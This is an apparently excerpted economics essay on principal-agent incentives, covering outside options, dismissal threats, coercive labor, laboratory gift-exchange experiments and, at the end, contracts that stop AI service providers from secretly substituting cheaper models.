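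The agent gets 16 only if the principal keeps supplying the input. A principal that expects shirking may refuse to deal with the agent at all, and the agent then gets 12, which is less than the captive agent's 13. So the right to leave after a bad signal can hurt the agent that holds it. It would then gain by giving up that right, if it could trust the principal afterwards.

### When the agent can leave

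The damage to incentives depends on the moment at which the agent can go. Suppose throughout that leaving is worth 12.

If the agent can leave only before it signs, the principal must offer a deal worth at least 12 on average. Working under the full threat is worth 13, so the agent signs. From then on it stands to lose 20, so it chooses to work. If leaving were worth 14 instead, the principal could add a signing payment of 1. The agent keeps that payment whatever happens later, so it does not weaken the threat.

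If the agent can also leave after choosing its effort, it matters whether it has already seen the signal. An agent that has to decide before the signal arrives gets 13 by working and staying, 10 by shirking and staying, and 12 by shirking and leaving, so it still chooses to work. An agent that can wait gets 16 by shirking, then staying if the signal is good and leaving if it is bad. A principal could therefore keep its threat of sanctions effective by requiring agents to give notice before the signal arrives.

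In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) study a principal who hires an expert, such as a stock picker. The expert can turn down the contract or walk away after doing the research. They note that this second chance to leave lets the agent earn rents in the classic moral hazard problem. It need not do so here, because an expert who has finished the research still doesn't know how the stock will perform, so the contract can penalize a wrong recommendation. If the expert is risk-neutral and the contract can impose penalties, the principal pays no more than it would if it could observe the research. A risk-averse expert does generally gain from being able to walk away.

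The last chance to leave comes while the sanction is running. An agent that must lose 2 before it can leave has, in effect, an outside option of 10, which is just low enough for the threat to work. The agent may also leave for a while and then come back. In the repeated relationship of the previous section, a very patient agent with nothing else to do averaged 8 a period, and an average spell of 1.25 periods without the input was enough to keep it working. If it can earn 4 a period elsewhere during the spell, it loses only 4 for each period away, and the spell has to average 2.5 periods. If it can earn 7, the spell has to average 10 periods. If it can earn 8 or more, no spell is long enough to keep it working.

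The agent averages 8 in all of these cases, because the longer spells away offset what it earns elsewhere. But the principal is now without the agent for a third of the time when outside work pays 4 and two thirds when it pays 7, compared with a fifth before. Moderately well-paid temporary work therefore makes the principal worse off without making the agent better off.

### What the principal can do about it

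In the earlier single-task case, the agent can now leave for a payoff of 12 after a bad signal. The principal can restore effort by making success worth more, improving the signal, or making it costly to leave.

| | Sanction | Sanction needed | Share of working agents sanctioned | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy (the agent shirks) | 8 | 10 | – | 16 |
| Success worth 22 instead of 20 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 17 |
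| Three independent signals, sanction after two or more bad ones | 8 | 7.6 | 10% | 16.2 |
| Leaving costs the agent 2 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 15 |

In the second row the agent earns a rent of 5 above its outside option. This rent is q·c/(p − q), which does not depend on u, so better alternatives raise the total the principal must offer but not the rent. Since an input is useful only up to a limit, the extra 2 may have to be money.

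Making it costly to leave is the only remedy in the table that the agent would object to, and it is often the cheapest for the principal. Some of these costs arise without any action by the employer. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) lists search costs, moving costs and the loss of job-specific skills. An employer can add to them by paying less at first and more later, so that anyone who leaves early forfeits the later pay. But the employer is then tempted to dismiss people just before the higher pay begins, and new recruits have not yet built up anything to lose. Akerlof and Katz find that in a variety of simplified cases it is cheaper for the firm to pay a wage premium than to tolerate shirking early in the contract.

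A principal with political influence can make the agent's alternatives worse. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, examines 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. Freed workers could farm small plots instead of cutting cane. In the model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail farmers who squat on land. This makes life off the plantation less attractive, so the owners can pay lower wages.

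### Leaving after the result as a form of limited liability

In economics, an agent has limited liability if a contract cannot push its payoff below some floor, usually because the agent has no more money to take. The right to leave after the result also sets a floor. An agent that can leave with u never ends up with less than u, whatever the penalty, before counting the effort it has already made.

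Rasmusen's example of an executive without savings shows how the two floors on pay combine. The firm cannot fine the executive, so it pays 25 after a large profit and nothing otherwise. If the executive could also leave on learning of a bad result and take another job worth 5, the firm would have to pay 30 after a large profit and 5 otherwise to keep the executive in both cases. The incentive is the same because the two payments still differ by 25, and the executive is 5 better off.

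Englmaier, Muehlheusser and Roider (2012), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts under Moral Hazard*, prove this for agents who choose how hard to work. In their model, effort e is the probability that a project turns out well, and it costs the agent e²/2. The agent learns the result, then decides whether to stay, and the principal gets nothing if the agent leaves. When the outside option is a fixed amount, the best contract adds that amount to the agent's pay whether the project turns out well or badly, which leaves effort unchanged.

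Effort collapsed when the agent in the table could leave for 12 because the principal could not raise the value of success above 20. A principal who pays the agent can respond to a better outside option by raising pay for both success and failure, which keeps the sanction the same size. But when the principal provides an input of limited value instead, the value of success cannot rise past that limit, so a better outside option leaves less room for the sanction.

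The results change when effort also improves the agent's alternatives. An engineer who works hard on a project may learn enough to start a rival company. Englmaier and colleagues cite a study of fast-growing firms in which 71% of founders used ideas they had come across in an earlier job. Suppose leaving is worth 2e to the engineer, and the project is worth 3.4 to the principal if it turns out well and 3 otherwise. The efficient effort is 0.4. If the engineer could not leave, the principal would pay a bonus of only 0.2, because a larger one would cost more than it added to the project's expected value, and the engineer would choose an effort of 0.2.

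An engineer who is free to leave can work flat out and walk away with 2, gaining 1.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the effort. The principal has to guarantee at least that much, however much effort it asks for. The principal keeps whatever the project gains from effort beyond this fixed sum, so it now wants the efficient effort. It pays 1.42 after a bad result and 1.82 after a good one. The engineer's effort doubles to 0.4. The two sides' combined payoff rises only from 3.06 to 3.08, but the engineer's payoff rises from 0.02 to 1.5 and the principal's falls from 3.04 to 1.58.

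This works only if effort matters moderately to the project. In this example, it stops working once the gap between a good and a bad project exceeds about 0.5. When effort matters a lot, keeping the agent in every case becomes so expensive that the principal may prefer to let the agent go after a bad result, even though the project is still worth more than the agent's outside option. Englmaier and colleagues compare this to the up-or-out policies of law and consulting firms, which may give someone a tiny bonus as a hint to resign. Under such a contract, a better outside option can harm the agent, because the principal relies on that option to motivate the agent and cuts the reward. If the two sides can renegotiate, the agent stays, since both gain from a new offer.

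Courts often hesitate to enforce clauses that forbid employees to work for competitors, and California does not enforce them at all. Englmaier and colleagues see some support for this reluctance in their model, but only in cases where the freedom to leave produces the efficient effort.

### Unemployment as the sanction

So far u has been a given number, but in a labor market it depends on what other employers are doing. If every employer offers the same job and is hiring, a dismissed worker can start again the next day and loses nothing. In the running example, u then equals V and the sanction is zero. The threat of dismissal works only if the agent loses at least 10, half of the input's value of 20, by having to look for another job.

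Shapiro and Stiglitz built a model of a whole economy on this point. All workers are alike and so are all firms. A worker receives a wage w, and effort costs c per year. Employers catch shirkers at a rate d per year and dismiss them. Jobs also end for unrelated reasons at a rate b, unemployed workers find jobs at a rate a, and they receive benefits z while they look. With r as the interest rate, the value of having a job rather than not having one is

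(w − c − z)/(r + a + b),

as Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, writes it. The numerator is what the job adds each year. The denominator measures how quickly that advantage fades, since an employed worker may lose the job anyway and an unemployed one will soon find another. A worker has reason not to shirk if d times this value is at least c, which is the familiar effort condition with d in place of the signal gap.

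In a steady state, as many people find jobs as lose them. That ties a to the unemployment rate U and turns the condition into

w ≥ z + c + (c/d)·(r + b/U).

This is the no-shirking condition. Suppose effort costs 3 a year, a shirker lasts a year on average before being caught, an ordinary job lasts five years, interest is 5% and there are no benefits.

| Unemployment rate | Average time out of work after losing a job | Lowest wage that prevents shirking |
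|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 15.2 |
| 10% | 7 months | 9.2 |
| 20% | 15 months | 6.2 |

As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit, so in this model workers will not exert effort at full employment. A firm could make its workers fear dismissal by paying more than other firms, but every firm has the same reason to raise wages, and once they all have, a job at one is again no better than a job at another. However, firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a threat again. The unemployed would work for less, but no employer will hire them at a lower wage because they would then shirk.

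Firms in the model dismiss shirkers instead of cutting their pay, since a worker on a lower wage would have more reason to shirk again. Unemployment benefits of 2 raise every wage in the table by 2. When one firm hires more people, workers dismissed elsewhere find jobs sooner, which weakens the threat of dismissal at other firms. Shapiro and Stiglitz therefore argue for a small tax on job turnover.

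Employers in this economy never mistake a worker for a shirker, so nobody is falsely sanctioned. If the condition is extended so that employers also dismiss one hard-working employee in ten each year by mistake, the lowest workable wage at 10% unemployment rises from 9.2 to 12.2. The wage rises because a job that may end by mistake is worth less, and the vacancies created by these dismissals make it easier to find another.

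Shapiro and Stiglitz say their strongest assumption is that all workers are identical. Under this assumption, a dismissal carries no stigma, because the next employer knows that any worker would have shirked at that wage. In practice, employers ask about past jobs, and the fear of a bad record can discipline workers even at full employment. Shapiro and Stiglitz conjecture that unemployment would still play some part, especially for people whose poor records leave them little reputation to lose.

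A shared record stops agents from starting over, as fingerprints stopped Malawian defaulters from applying again under a new name. It also increases the harm from each mistaken sanction. If the record reduces an agent's outside option from 10 to zero, the sanction doubles from 10 to 20. Agents who work then lose an average of 4 to false sanctions instead of 2, and effort does not improve because a sanction of 10 was already enough.

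### Agents who cannot leave

For most of history, a large share of workers could not freely leave their employers. In *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, Chwe (1990) uses a principal-agent model to study when an employer would threaten pain, and finds that pain falls on people with bad alternatives. Chwe uses this result to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults.

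The running example shows why. The employer needs a gap of 10 between the worker's payoffs after success and failure. Suppose it can inflict pain at no cost to itself, and the worker accepts any job worth at least their outside option, u, on average. The cheapest contract then gives the worker u + 5 after a success and u − 5 after a failure. A worker with an outside option of 12 receives 17 or 7, and so is paid either way. A worker with an outside option of 2 has an equally strong incentive, but receives 7 after a success and −3 after a failure, which means that the employer punishes failure with pain.

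Chwe's employer takes the worker's outside option as given. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), the employer can lower it by force, such as by hiring guards, confiscating identity papers or influencing the courts. Suppose force lowers the second worker's outside option from 2 to 1. Pay after a success falls from 7 to 6, which saves the employer 0.8 on average, because four workers in five succeed. The worker loses a full 1, because the worker is also worse off after a failure, which saves the employer nothing. The employer also has to pay for the guards.

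Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in their model coercion raises effort but always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker. High output on slave plantations is therefore not evidence that slavery was efficient. Coercion is most profitable for employers who want a lot of effort, because their workers succeed often and would otherwise collect the reward each time they did. Workers with better alternatives exert less effort and suffer less coercion.

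Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider workers who can run away after the result is known. They find that force still lowers combined welfare, as long as the employer can hurt a late runaway no more than an early one. This holds even though force stops workers from escaping the penalties that motivate their effort.

The model helps with an old dispute about whether a shortage of workers increases or reduces coercion. A shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, but it also improves their options elsewhere. After the Black Death in Western Europe, serfs could run away to towns, and serfdom declined. In Eastern Europe, coercion increased when the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the region had fewer and weaker towns to run to, while Western demand kept grain prices high. This explanation interprets two well-known episodes but does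 not test the model.

Coercion has limits even for an employer who cares only about profit. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman 2010) describes a theory that some rebel groups recruit children because able people have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so threats work only on people without such alternatives. Coerced workers also have reason to avoid becoming more productive, since employers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model coerce productive workers more. They would rather learn skills they can use elsewhere, and may even sabotage the employer's equipment.

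That may be one reason why slavery was common in heavy work and rarer in work that needed care. Fenoaltea (1984) gives a different reason in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*. Pain can make people work hard, but it is poor at making them careful. Rasmusen points out that some slaveowners in the American South paid wages to the people they enslaved, though no law required it. Wages were more useful for skilled jobs such as carpentry than for picking cotton.

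### Protection against weaker incentives

Letting agents leave can reduce what they lose when they are sanctioned despite having worked. In the running example, a captive agent that works loses 20 in one case out of five. An agent that can leave for 10 works just as hard and loses half as much. The right to leave also protects the agent from a principal that abuses its position. If the principal withholds the input whatever the signal, a captive agent that worked ends up with −3, whereas one that can leave for 12 ends up with 9. This protection matters most when only the principal sees the signal, because the agent cannot prove that the principal lied. The principal also has a reason to be honest if lying would drive away a good agent.

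The argument against giving the agent a right to leave is that an agent who shirked can use it after a bad signal, just as an unlucky one can. The principal could not limit the right to unlucky agents without observing effort, and if it could observe effort, it would not need to threaten sanctions based on the signal.

The strength of this objection depends on whether the principal can raise the reward. Let S be the value of a success to the principal. If the reward is fixed at 20, the combined payoff of principal and agent is 0.8S + 13 when the agent is captive and 0.5S + 16 when it can leave for 12. Captivity gives the higher combined payoff if S is above 10. But if the principal can add a bonus of 2 after a success, the agent that can leave also works, and the combined payoff is 0.8S + 15.4. This is 2.4 more than under captivity, because an agent that fails moves on to something worth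 12 instead of sitting idle.

The principal may still prefer an agent that cannot leave, because the bonus costs the principal 1.6 on average and the gain goes to the agent. So a principal's wish to restrict leaving is poor evidence that the restriction is worthwhile. The case for a restriction is stronger when the input is the only reward available and is already as valuable as it can be.

Even then, the principal can let the agent refuse the contract and leave between tasks, as long as the agent has to decide before it knows the result. With u = 12, that restriction is enough to make the agent work. But it protects an unlucky agent no better than captivity does, because the agent can no longer leave once it learns that it has failed, and it loses the full 20.

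## What experiments with people have found

In the models so far, agents weigh effort against the sanction, and principals know how to make an effective threat. Experiments can test both assumptions because the experimenter sees the effort that the principal cannot.

### Visible and hidden luck

Rubin and Sheremeta (2015), in *Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks*, assigned 216 students at an American university to be principals or agents. The principal offered a wage and asked for an effort between 0 and 14, but could not enforce the request. The agent received the wage whatever effort e they chose. Effort cost the agent e²/2 points and earned the principal 10e. After seeing the result, the principal could add up to 50 points to the agent's payoff or take up to 50 away, and paid a tenth of that amount. The students played ten rounds, changing partners at random after each round.

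A principal who cares only about money never pays to give a bonus or impose a fine, so an agent who expects this makes no effort. Economists call this setup a gift-exchange game because any effort above zero looks like a gift in return for a generous wage.

In one version, the result showed the agent's effort exactly. In the other two, luck raised or lowered the result by up to 2 units of effort. The principal saw effort and luck separately in one of these versions, and only their total in the other. A later replication in Innsbruck used the same design.

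| | No luck | Visible luck | Hidden luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort, original study | 6.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Average effort, replication | 5.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Combined payoff, original study | 38 | 26 | 25 |
| Combined payoff, replication | 40 | 39 | 24 |

Hidden luck reduced effort by more than a quarter in both studies. It reduced the combined payoff by even more, but about half of that loss came from smaller bonuses and larger fines. A bonus of 10 cost the principal only 1 in this game, so smaller bonuses lowered the combined payoff. An ordinary bonus costs an employer as much as the worker receives, so the fall in effort is a better measure of the harm.

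Effort fell about as much as the agents' incentives would suggest. Because effort e costs e²/2, one more unit costs about e, so an agent who cared only about money would choose an effort equal to the reward for one more unit. In Rubin and Sheremeta's estimates, that reward was 3.8 points without luck, 2.3 with visible luck and 2.1 with hidden luck. Agents chose efforts of 6.4, 4.7 and 4.7, each about 2.5 more than money alone would justify. The extra effort was probably a response to the wage, since agents worked harder for principals who paid more. This comparison is only suggestive, because the estimates are averages and wages fell along with effort.

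In theory, visible luck should do no harm, since a principal who sees the effort can ignore the luck. The replication fits this, as its principals rewarded each unit of effort almost as strongly with visible luck as without it. They also took about 19 points from an agent who did less than they had asked, plus a smaller deduction for each missing unit.

Principals could not apply this pass mark accurately when luck was hidden, because an agent who did exactly what the principal asked still had a 40% chance of producing less. Principals seem to have made allowances for bad luck, since they fined only 8% of the agents who had done at least what they asked, compared with 2% when luck was visible. But making allowances also spares some agents who shirked, which reduces the incentive to work.

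The original study found that visible luck did as much harm as hidden luck. Rubin and Sheremeta attribute this to principals responding to outcomes as well as effort. Among agents who did less than the principal had asked, those with bad luck lost 11 points on average and those with good luck lost 3, even though the principal could see each agent's luck.

But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because principals in the replication responded to luck about as strongly and visible luck did little harm there. The two studies differed most in the first round with visible luck, when principals in the original study fined a third of the agents who had met the request, compared with 7% in the replication. Those agents may have concluded that effort would not protect them. They then worked less, so they had little chance to discover that principals usually rewarded effort. The first-round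 difference could be due to chance, but if this explanation is right, a few false sanctions at the start can do lasting damage. The models don't include this effect because the agents in them already know how the principal will behave.

*The effect of random shocks on reciprocal behavior in dynamic principal-agent settings* (Kerschbamer and Oexl, 2021) compared these one-round pairings with pairs that stayed together for five rounds. With hidden luck, the pairs that stayed together averaged an effort of 5.6, compared with 4.2 in the one-round pairings, and their combined payoff returned to 40. Without luck, staying together made no significant difference.

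Staying together for five rounds could help because good and bad luck partly cancel out, and because the principal can respond to a poor result with a worse offer in the next round. To separate these effects, Kerschbamer and Oexl ran a version in which one contract covered all five rounds, so luck still averaged out but the principal could not change the terms. Hidden luck then did about as much harm as it did to pairs that met for one round. In the theory of long reviews, a principal gains from judging several results together. That gain did not appear here, though five rounds may be too few to show it.

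### Weak sanctions and unannounced ones

Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015) removed the noise and varied the sanction in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?* Their 216 participants were students at Williams College and were divided equally among six versions of a gift-exchange game. An effort of 1, 2 or 3 cost the agent 4, 10 or 18 points and earned the principal 30 points per unit. In five of the versions, the principal could spend up to 5 points to punish each level of effort. Each point spent took 1 point from the agent if the sanction was weak and 3 if it was strong.

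With an exact signal, the effort condition requires only that the sanction be at least as large as the cost of effort. A weak sanction of up to 5 points is enough to secure an effort of 1, and a strong one of up to 15 is enough for 2 but not for 3. In two versions, the principal announced its sanctions before the agent chose an effort, while in the others the agent learned of them only afterwards.

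| Sanction | Average wage | Average effort | Combined gain after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 1.06 | 26.3 |
| Weak, announced | 32.9 | 0.59 | 10.2 |
| Strong, announced | 36.0 | 1.30 | 26.8 |
| Weak, unannounced | 47.1 | 0.88 | 19.8 |
| Strong, unannounced | 35.4 | 0.91 | 16.6 |
| Strong, chosen after seeing the effort | 50.0 | 1.12 | 22.5 |

The weak announced sanction nearly halved effort, mostly because wages were lower. Principals who could threaten a sanction paid 16 points less, and each point of wage added about 0.02 units of effort, so lower wages account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.5-unit drop. Aquino and colleagues find little sign that agents cut effort out of spite at the threat.

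Many principals also designed their threats badly. Only 37% of the weak sanction schedules made an effort of 1 the agent's best choice, and the rest gave agents no financial reason to work. Some principals punished an effort of 1 almost as heavily as no effort. With strong sanctions, 57% of the schedules gave agents a reason to work. Principals improved with practice, and by the last of their five turns, the combined gain was 35 points with strong announced sanctions and 19 without sanctions.

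Over the whole experiment, strong announced sanctions raised the average principal's payoff from 83 to 102 points but lowered the average agent's from 63 to 45. In the model of ancient farming, the threat of dismissal likewise leaves farmers worse off.

The unannounced sanctions test whether a threat works when the principal hasn't committed to it in advance. In the strong version, principals took an average of 7.5 points for no effort and 5.4 points for an effort of 1. Working therefore reduced an agent's expected loss by about 2 points but cost 4, so these sanctions gave agents no reason to work.

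### Punishment within a group

In a public good game, group members decide whether to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, and each can then pay to punish the others. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, found that when everyone could see who had contributed, more severe punishments led to higher average payoffs.

In the next version of the experiment, noise gave a contributor a 10% chance of appearing to the others as someone who had kept the money. An ordinary punishment option now left people worse off than having no punishment, even after many rounds. A severe option left them about as well off as having no punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only covered the cost of the punishments.

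In theory, so little noise should do less damage. If people who keep their money always appear to have done so, L is 10, and the smallest sanction that deters them would cost contributors, on average, only a ninth of what they lose by contributing. But the theory assumes a principal who deliberately chooses that sanction, whereas group members who decide separately whether to punish have no easy way to settle on it.

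In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) let groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. Compared with individual punishment, voting increased cooperation and average payoffs, whether or not monitoring was noisy. Voting seems to have worked mainly by reducing antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who cooperate.

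People may also prefer not to punish on weak evidence. *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which participants could pay for better information about what the others had done. Most paid a modest price for perfect information, and almost nobody bought a cheaper, partial improvement. Participants who kept the noisy signal rarely punished anyone. Those who paid for better information punished people who failed to cooperate, and efficiency rose substantially.

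People who are unwilling to punish on a noisy signal will find it hard to make a threat believable unless they can first check what happened.

### Leaving a partnership

In the earlier models, an agent leaves when it can do better elsewhere. In *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015) studied when people actually leave. Their 316 participants, nearly all of them students in Jena, worked with three anonymous partners in turn, for 8 to 14 rounds each.

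In each round, both partners decided whether to join a common project or work alone, and then chose an effort between 0 and 10. The common project succeeded with probability √(total effort/22), so if both chose 4, it had a 60% chance. When it succeeded, each partner received 20 points in half of the sessions, while in the rest one received 24 and the other 16. Each point of effort reduced a partner's own payoff by one point. Partners saw whether the project had succeeded, but never saw each other's effort.

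The researchers varied how attractive it was to leave. In two versions, anyone who worked alone received a bonus of free effort. A bonus of 4 raised the chance of success as much as a partner who contributed 4 would have.

| Alternative to the common project | Share of decisions with both partners in the project | Average payoff when both were in it | Average payoff overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
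| Working alone for no pay | 98% | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Working alone without a bonus | 87% | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Working alone with a bonus of 2 | 63% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Working alone with a bonus of 4 | 30% | 8.1 | 7.2 |

Effort in common projects did not appear to depend on how good the alternative was, and the payoff in those projects stayed at about 8. The experiment found neither of the effects that theory predicts. In theory, a better alternative should reduce effort in the common project, because losing a partner becomes less of a threat, and the partnerships that survive should be better, because people can leave lazy partners.

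Instead, people left partnerships that were working. In 158 of the 178 departures in the last three versions in the table, the person leaving expected their partner to contribute more than the bonus. But people who left underestimated the chance that their partner would stay by 20 to 29 percentage points. They had some reason to fear being left, since someone left alone in the common project earned only about 3 or 4 points on average.

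A failed project also made people more likely to leave, even after accounting for how it changed their beliefs about their partner. Since projects sometimes failed even when partners worked hard, some of these departures punished people who had done their share.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that barriers to leaving made people better off, but this is less clear for the version with the largest bonus, which was 4. Someone working alone in that version could have earned about 8.6 points on average by choosing the best effort, more than partners earned together, but people who worked alone actually earned 7.4. An earlier paper on the same game, *Partnerships, Imperfect Monitoring and Outside Options* (Crosetto, Gaudeul and Riener, 2012), found that people put too much effort into their own projects. Part of the loss in the version with the largest bonus therefore came from people choosing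 the wrong effort when they worked alone, rather than from the outside option itself.

These partners also had equal power. Neither could sanction the other except by leaving or making less effort, so the experiment does not test whether the right to leave protects an agent from an abusive principal.

Gaudeul and colleagues know of only one other experiment, by Wilson and Wu, that combines noisy results with the option to leave. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Players saw the results but not each other's choices. They left more often when leaving paid more, as theory predicts. They also cooperated more often, on average, when either player could end the relationship than when neither could.

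That last comparison may be misleading. Cooperation usually declines over time, so relationships that end early add only their more cooperative rounds to the average. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that this would raise the average even if the option to leave made nobody more cooperative.

### Withheld credit in Malawi

The fingerprinting experiment in Malawi comes closest to the model, since the lender threatened to withhold an input that farmers needed. It covered 214 clubs with 3,206 farmers, of whom 1,147 took out a loan. Loan officers did not seem to remember which clubs had given fingerprints, and they treated both groups alike, so the improvement in repayment came from what the farmers expected.

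Among the riskiest fifth of borrowers, fingerprinting raised the share of the loan repaid by the due date by about 51 percentage points, in a comparison of clubs from the same area that joined in the same week. The effect on the share eventually repaid was smaller, about 33 points, because some borrowers in this group who weren't fingerprinted paid late. Across all borrowers, fingerprinting raised the share eventually repaid by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. As the effort condition suggests, a stronger threat makes little difference to people who would have repaid anyway.

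Giné and colleagues also surveyed 520 of the borrowers about their farming. In the riskiest group, fingerprinted farmers used about $45 more in purchased inputs on their paprika, compared with a group average of $51. This estimate is uncertain, and seed was the only individual input that clearly increased. Fingerprinting did not reduce the inputs used on other crops, so farmers who were not fingerprinted had probably sold or bartered some of their inputs rather than using them on other crops.

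The survey's closest measures of hidden effort, how often farmers weeded and how much manure they applied, showed no clear change. There is therefore strong evidence that the threat changed repayment, weaker evidence that it changed what farmers did with the inputs, and no evidence that it changed how hard they worked. The riskiest farmers also borrowed about $18 less when the lender had their fingerprints. Smaller loans are easier to repay, but unpaid debt fell by almost three times as much as borrowing did.

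The project's staff told farmers that every major rural lender would be able to look up their credit history by fingerprint, although Malawi had no credit bureau. A farmer who believed this expected default to cut off credit from other lenders as well as this one, so the experiment cannot separate the fear of losing this lender from the fear of losing the others.

Giné and colleagues estimate that the benefits of fingerprinting were 2.3 times its costs. The experiment shows that people respond to a believable threat to withhold an input. But the researchers followed the loans for only one season, so they could not measure the harm from false sanctions, in this case to farmers who defaulted because of bad weather and then lost their credit.

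### Small stakes, short horizons and fairness

The laboratory stakes were small. Rubin and Sheremeta paid $1 for every 10 points earned in one of ten rounds, chosen at random, so a fine of 10 points cost an agent 10 cents on average. A farmer who loses credit for seed and fertilizer may lose a season's cash crop. With more at stake, people might design threats more carefully than the principals at Williams College did, or be less willing to carry them out.

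The laboratory principals punished agents with fines, and none withheld an input. Fines destroyed value, as withholding does, because the principal paid to impose them and received nothing in return. But a fined agent could work just as productively in the next round, so these games cannot show whether agents stop trying once they have less to work with.

Most of the experiments were also short. Aquino and colleagues cite a public good experiment in which the option to punish reduced efficiency over 10 rounds but raised it substantially over 50. Some of the poor results above may therefore have occurred because people were still learning. But the ordinary punishments in Ambrus and Greiner's noisy game did harm even in the long run.

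Fairness motives are harder to allow for. They may fade with time. Kerschbamer and Oexl discuss a field experiment by Gneezy and List in which workers who received more than the advertised wage for entering data or raising funds worked harder, but only for the first few hours. In the laboratory, fairness motives strongly affected the results. Aquino and colleagues' agents made an average effort of about 1 even with no threat, whereas pure self-interest predicts zero. The weak sanction backfired mainly because principals cut wages, and wages mattered only because agents responded to generous ones with more effort. An agent that responds only to its own payoff would make no effort without a sanction, so even a weak sanction would be an improvement if the principal designed it well.

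## AI service providers and customers who can leave

A company that buys access to an AI model usually picks the model by name, sends it requests and gets text back. The provider, which is the agent, can answer some requests with a cheaper model and still bill for the one it advertised. The customer, which is the principal, sees only the answers, whose quality varies. The provider is a firm, so it responds to financial incentives whether or not its models do.

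*AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models because their answers did not fit the distribution expected of the model. This doesn't prove that all 11 cheated, because many providers add a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's request), and *AgentProv* finds that these prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that ordinary settings, such as how much randomness the provider allows, also change how unusual a model's answers look. A customer that acts on such a test may therefore sanction an honest provider.

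Better tests may be coming. *AgentProv* compares which software tools a model chooses in test situations, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions tested. But when a provider swaps models for only some requests, no single answer reveals the swap. A customer that can't verify the model has to rely on results, and the usual pricing doesn't depend on results. As Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out, paying per token rewards wordy answers, and a flat subscription rewards a provider for lowering quality to save money.

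### What the threat of leaving is worth

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) takes success rates and costs from a public leaderboard of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks at $27.03 per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05 per task. A provider that promises Opus but serves Sonnet therefore saves $18.98 per task and lowers the chance of success by 0.11. The effort condition implies that a failure must cost the provider at least $18.98/0.11, or about $173, for it to serve Opus.

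Suppose the customer pays a flat price per task and leaves for good after the first failure. The customer then stays for 2.6 tasks on average if the provider serves Opus and 2 if it serves Sonnet. The longer stay makes up for Opus's higher cost only if the price is at least $94 per task, 3.5 times what Opus costs to run. Competition would normally push the price well below that, so the provider would earn little from each customer and lose little when one left. Similarly, the threat of dismissal doesn't motivate workers at full employment, because they lose little if they are fired.

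Even at $94, the threat works only if the customer would leave because of a failure. If the provider knows the customer will stop after ten tasks whatever happens, a flat price gives it no reason to serve Opus.

### How the time of leaving can defeat performance pay

The customer could instead pay $173 for each success, which works if the number of tasks is fixed. But some customers need only one success, such as a proof of a particular theorem, and stop once they have it. The provider then collects one payment whichever model it uses, so it does better with the model that costs less per success. Opus costs $27.03 per attempt and succeeds 61% of the time, so a success costs 27.03/0.61 = $44.31 on average. Sonnet costs $8.05 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, so a success costs 8.05/0.50 = $16.10. The provider is $28.21 better off on average with Sonnet, and raising the payment doesn't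 change this. Velasevic and colleagues show that the provider does better with the cheaper model whenever the ratio of costs per attempt (here 3.36) exceeds the ratio of success rates (here 1.22).

It is less clear that this customer should want Opus. Sonnet needs only 0.36 more attempts on average, so Opus is worth its extra cost only if each failed attempt costs the customer more than about $78 in delay or checking. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the customer wants the better model. The problem does not arise for another pair of models on the same leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of tasks at $9.28 per task, and the high-effort version of Sonnet 3.7 solved 54% at $7.78. Sonnet 4.5 is cheaper per success, so a provider paid per success would choose it even for a customer who stops at the first success.

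For a job of known length, the contract with the lowest average cost pays only if every task succeeds, assuming the provider picks one model for the whole job. With two tasks, the customer would offer $311 for two successes and nothing otherwise. A provider serving Opus would earn $116 on average, compared with $211 if the customer paid for each success separately.

This contract doesn't work if the customer leaves after the first failed task. The record then always ends with a failure, so the provider never gets paid. Serving Opus until that point costs the provider $69 on average and serving Sonnet costs $16, so it will serve Sonnet if it serves the customer at all.

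### A payment that works for any exit rule

Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that makes the provider prefer the promised model whatever rule the customer uses to decide when to leave. The customer keeps a running score, the probability of the results so far under the cheap model divided by their probability under the promised one. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by q/p, where p and q are the probabilities of success under the promised and cheap models. Each failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p), the likelihood ratio of a bad signal. When the customer leaves, the customer pays a fixed sum if the score is 1 or less and nothing if it is higher.

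For Opus and Sonnet, a success multiplies the score by 0.82 and a failure multiplies it by 1.28. The customer therefore pays if at least five tasks in nine have succeeded.

To compare this contract with the others in a smaller example, suppose the better model succeeds three times in four and costs 1 per task, the cheap model succeeds once in four and costs nothing, and the customer stays for at most two tasks. The table shows how much more the provider earns on average by using the better model. If the number is negative, the provider will use the cheap one.

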